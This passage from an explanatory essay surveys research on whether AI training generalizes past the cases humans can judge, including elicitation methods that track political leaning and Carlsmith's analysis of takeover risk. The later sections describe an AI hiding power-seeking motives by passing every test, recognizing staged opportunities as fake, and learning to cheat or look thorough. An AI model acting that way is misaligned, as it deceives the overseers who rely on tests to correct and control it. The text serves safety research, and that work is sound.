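With only the first two ratings, a developer who ignores beliefs concludes that flaws are harmless. A developer who models beliefs avoids that error but still cannot determine the value of a flaw, so even a reward function that gives points for flaws would fit. The third rating lets this developer determine the penalty, while a developer who ignores beliefs would average it with the second and infer only half of the true penalty.

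Lang and Forré prove that ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the judged cases together cover every combination of features that can occur, a condition much like feature coverage in offline reinforcement learning. An evaluator can therefore miss many flaws and still provide enough information, as long as they sometimes notice one and the developer knows what they believed in each case.

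Knowing this is hard because nobody has a list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré suggest building a substitute from the internal features of a large AI model. The substitute doesn't have to match the person's own features, but it must be able to express everything those features can. A more flexible substitute can leave more ambiguity, so it may need more feedback. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper stipulates the right answers in its examples. The developer also needs to know that the second program contained a flaw. That is realistic when an expert can later find what a hurried evaluator missed, but not when nobody has recognized that kind of flaw.

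### When failure leaves no sign

Christiano and Taylor are both skeptical of such generalization. Christiano's skepticism came up in a discussion of a system that estimates whether mathematical statements are true. Developers could train it only on statements simple enough to check, and would then have to trust its estimates for complicated statements that nobody could check. In the experiments above, someone could always check the answers, so researchers could discard a method that failed and report one that worked. Developers don't have that option when humans can't judge the answers.

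Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that researchers have also tested these methods on unusually convenient data. They built less convenient tests and used the answers only to score the methods. One method learned to detect truth in a Llama model's internal activity by training only on number comparisons, an easy task with known answers. Others used no labels. Some of these looked for a pattern in the activity that took opposite values for contradictory statements, assuming that truth would be the most prominent such pattern.

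The methods' labels often depended on something other than correctness. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

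The methods also gave little warning when a question had no factual answer. On a mixture of math solutions and political value judgments, they were about as confident about the politics as about the math. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues warn that if developers used such methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, a failure could go undetected until it became catastrophic.

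The same experiments also provide some of the better evidence for optimism. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method trained on comparing numbers had an 87% chance of ranking a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. The two tasks are very different, and the result fits a suggestion by Hase and colleagues that easy examples may work by activating a general representation of truth. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that chance was only 67%. The tests also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods, so they don't show that those methods fail in the same way.

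Even without answers to the hardest cases, developers can measure how performance changes as the gap between training and testing widens, and avoid relying on a method whose accuracy is already falling at the edge of what people can check. They can also choose problems where success is easier to measure. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe fixing known alignment failures as a good task for automated AI researchers, partly because benchmarks can measure success. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgment lets their errors go undetected.

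### Principles and reasons

Developers can also tell a model in words what they want. In the earlier example, where better answers were always both more accurate and longer, even a million comparisons could not show how much of an answer's value came from accuracy and how much from length. Telling the model that "length has no value in itself" would settle this. The model's understanding of those words must then hold in cases humans cannot judge. That understanding comes from pretraining and may apply to cases very different from any judged example.

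In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used written principles this way in a method they called *constitutional AI*. A language model criticized and revised its own answers according to a short list of principles, and the team trained it on the revisions. The model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the team used these comparisons, instead of human ones, to train a reward model to predict which answers were less harmful. The team tested the method by having people compare the finished models' answers. The result is good evidence that principles can replace many individual judgments, but the test covered only answers that people could still judge.

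Training a grader on reasons can also help it generalize better than training it on verdicts alone. Ye and Benton found this when they trained graders on written critiques instead of scores alone. But an expert could still check the stories in that experiment, so it did not test cases that humans cannot judge.

Documents about how AI systems behave may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the hypothesis that models trained on stories of misaligned AI learn to behave that way. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of documents. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The researchers decided in advance which responses counted as misaligned, so this study also tested cases people understood.

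A principle guides a model only where the model recognizes that it applies. The prompts in Canavan and colleagues' political test were explicitly about factual correctness, but most methods followed political leaning anyway. Those models were not trained to follow instructions and could not reason before answering, so current assistants might do much better. But even a model that tries to obey "report every security flaw" can report only the flaws it recognizes. And if people grade the reports, training may still reward reports for looking complete.

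### Asking which extension is meant

Stuart Armstrong, lead author on the CoinRun replication, proposes leaving the ambiguity open until a person can resolve it. He calls this *value extrapolation*, or concept extrapolation. The system looks for several ways to extend a value that all fit the judged cases, finds new cases where they disagree, and asks a person which extension is meant. In the CoinRun experiment described earlier, one human choice between two candidates helped make the agent more successful, and the researchers could measure this because the game records whether the agent gets the coin.

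A person can choose between candidate extensions by judging one case that separates them, and the chosen extension then applies everywhere, including to cases too hard for the person to judge. Ten yes-or-no answers can be enough to pick out one of 1,024 candidates. This works only if the right extension is among the candidates and people can judge cases where the candidates disagree.

For the code review, two candidate objectives might be "finds the flaws" and "looks thorough". The engineers can't tell which one a review of a million lines satisfies, but they could tell on a short program in which a colleague had hidden a flaw. Rewarding only the reviews that found it would rule out "looks thorough", but not "finds the kinds of flaw that colleagues know how to hide". No test with hidden flaws can separate that objective from "finds the flaws", because the two differ only on flaws that nobody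 knows how to hide.

Canavan and colleagues tried a related idea without asking a person. They combined up to 256 candidate patterns from a model's internal activity, hoping that one of them would represent truth. Some combinations did not confuse political leaning with factual accuracy. But when the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, they still tended to track how toxic the comments were. More candidates sometimes helped, but the method still needed a reliable way to choose among them.

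### No room for mistakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a different obstacle, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". An advanced AI system may someday be able to seize power or cause some other catastrophe, and people may be relying on its motives to keep it from doing so. Developers can train and test the system only in situations where it has no such opportunity. If it behaves badly when it has one, they may not get another try.

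Some cases are too dangerous to test, which is a different problem from being unable to judge the result. Everyone might recognize an attempted takeover, but nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a model would attempt one. In the code review example, the company could run as many reviews as it liked and still not know which were good. Carlsmith points out that the two problems make each other worse. If people fail to detect lying or cheating in safe situations and reward it, they may instill motives that lead to worse behavior in dangerous ones.

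Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People often make this kind of judgment about each other. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. An AI system also needs to behave safely only in the situations it meets, not in every imaginable one. And a system that learned to cheat on tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world, though Carlsmith considers it an open question which training flaws lead to which kinds of failure.

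He illustrates the optimistic case with a button that gives an AI system more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train the system not to press it, but they can't include fans of the Miami Dolphins football team in training or testing. They can, however, leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test whether the system leaves the button alone when it first meets each group. If it does, there is little reason to expect it to press the button when it meets Dolphins fans.

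This evidence is stronger when developers test more shifts and when those shifts are more similar to the one that matters. If a system passes 20 such tests and each is a random draw from the same population of shifts, developers can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 14% of that population. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. But these limits don't apply to a system's first real chance to seize power, because that chance is not a random draw from a population of safe situations. Carlsmith accepts that safe tests may miss what is different about it, especially if the system has also become more capable. He therefore recommends increasing a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and testing it again before it gets any.

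The reasoning also depends on the system not trying to mislead its developers. A power-seeking system that understood its situation would leave the button alone in every test, so developers could learn nothing about its motives from 300 successes. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the problem. Developers could stage fake opportunities to seize power, but a capable system might recognize them as fake and wait for a real one. Tools for reading a model's internal reasoning could help, though he worries that even moderately successful tools could miss dangerous cases.

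If developers get systems that behave honestly wherever it is safe to test them, those systems could help study the remaining risks. Each generation would only have to get the next one right, rather than foresee everything a far more capable successor might do. Carlsmith still expects that the systems' behavior may remain partly unpredictable when they move from safe to dangerous situations. He notes that the same would be true of a trusted human given the power to take over the world.
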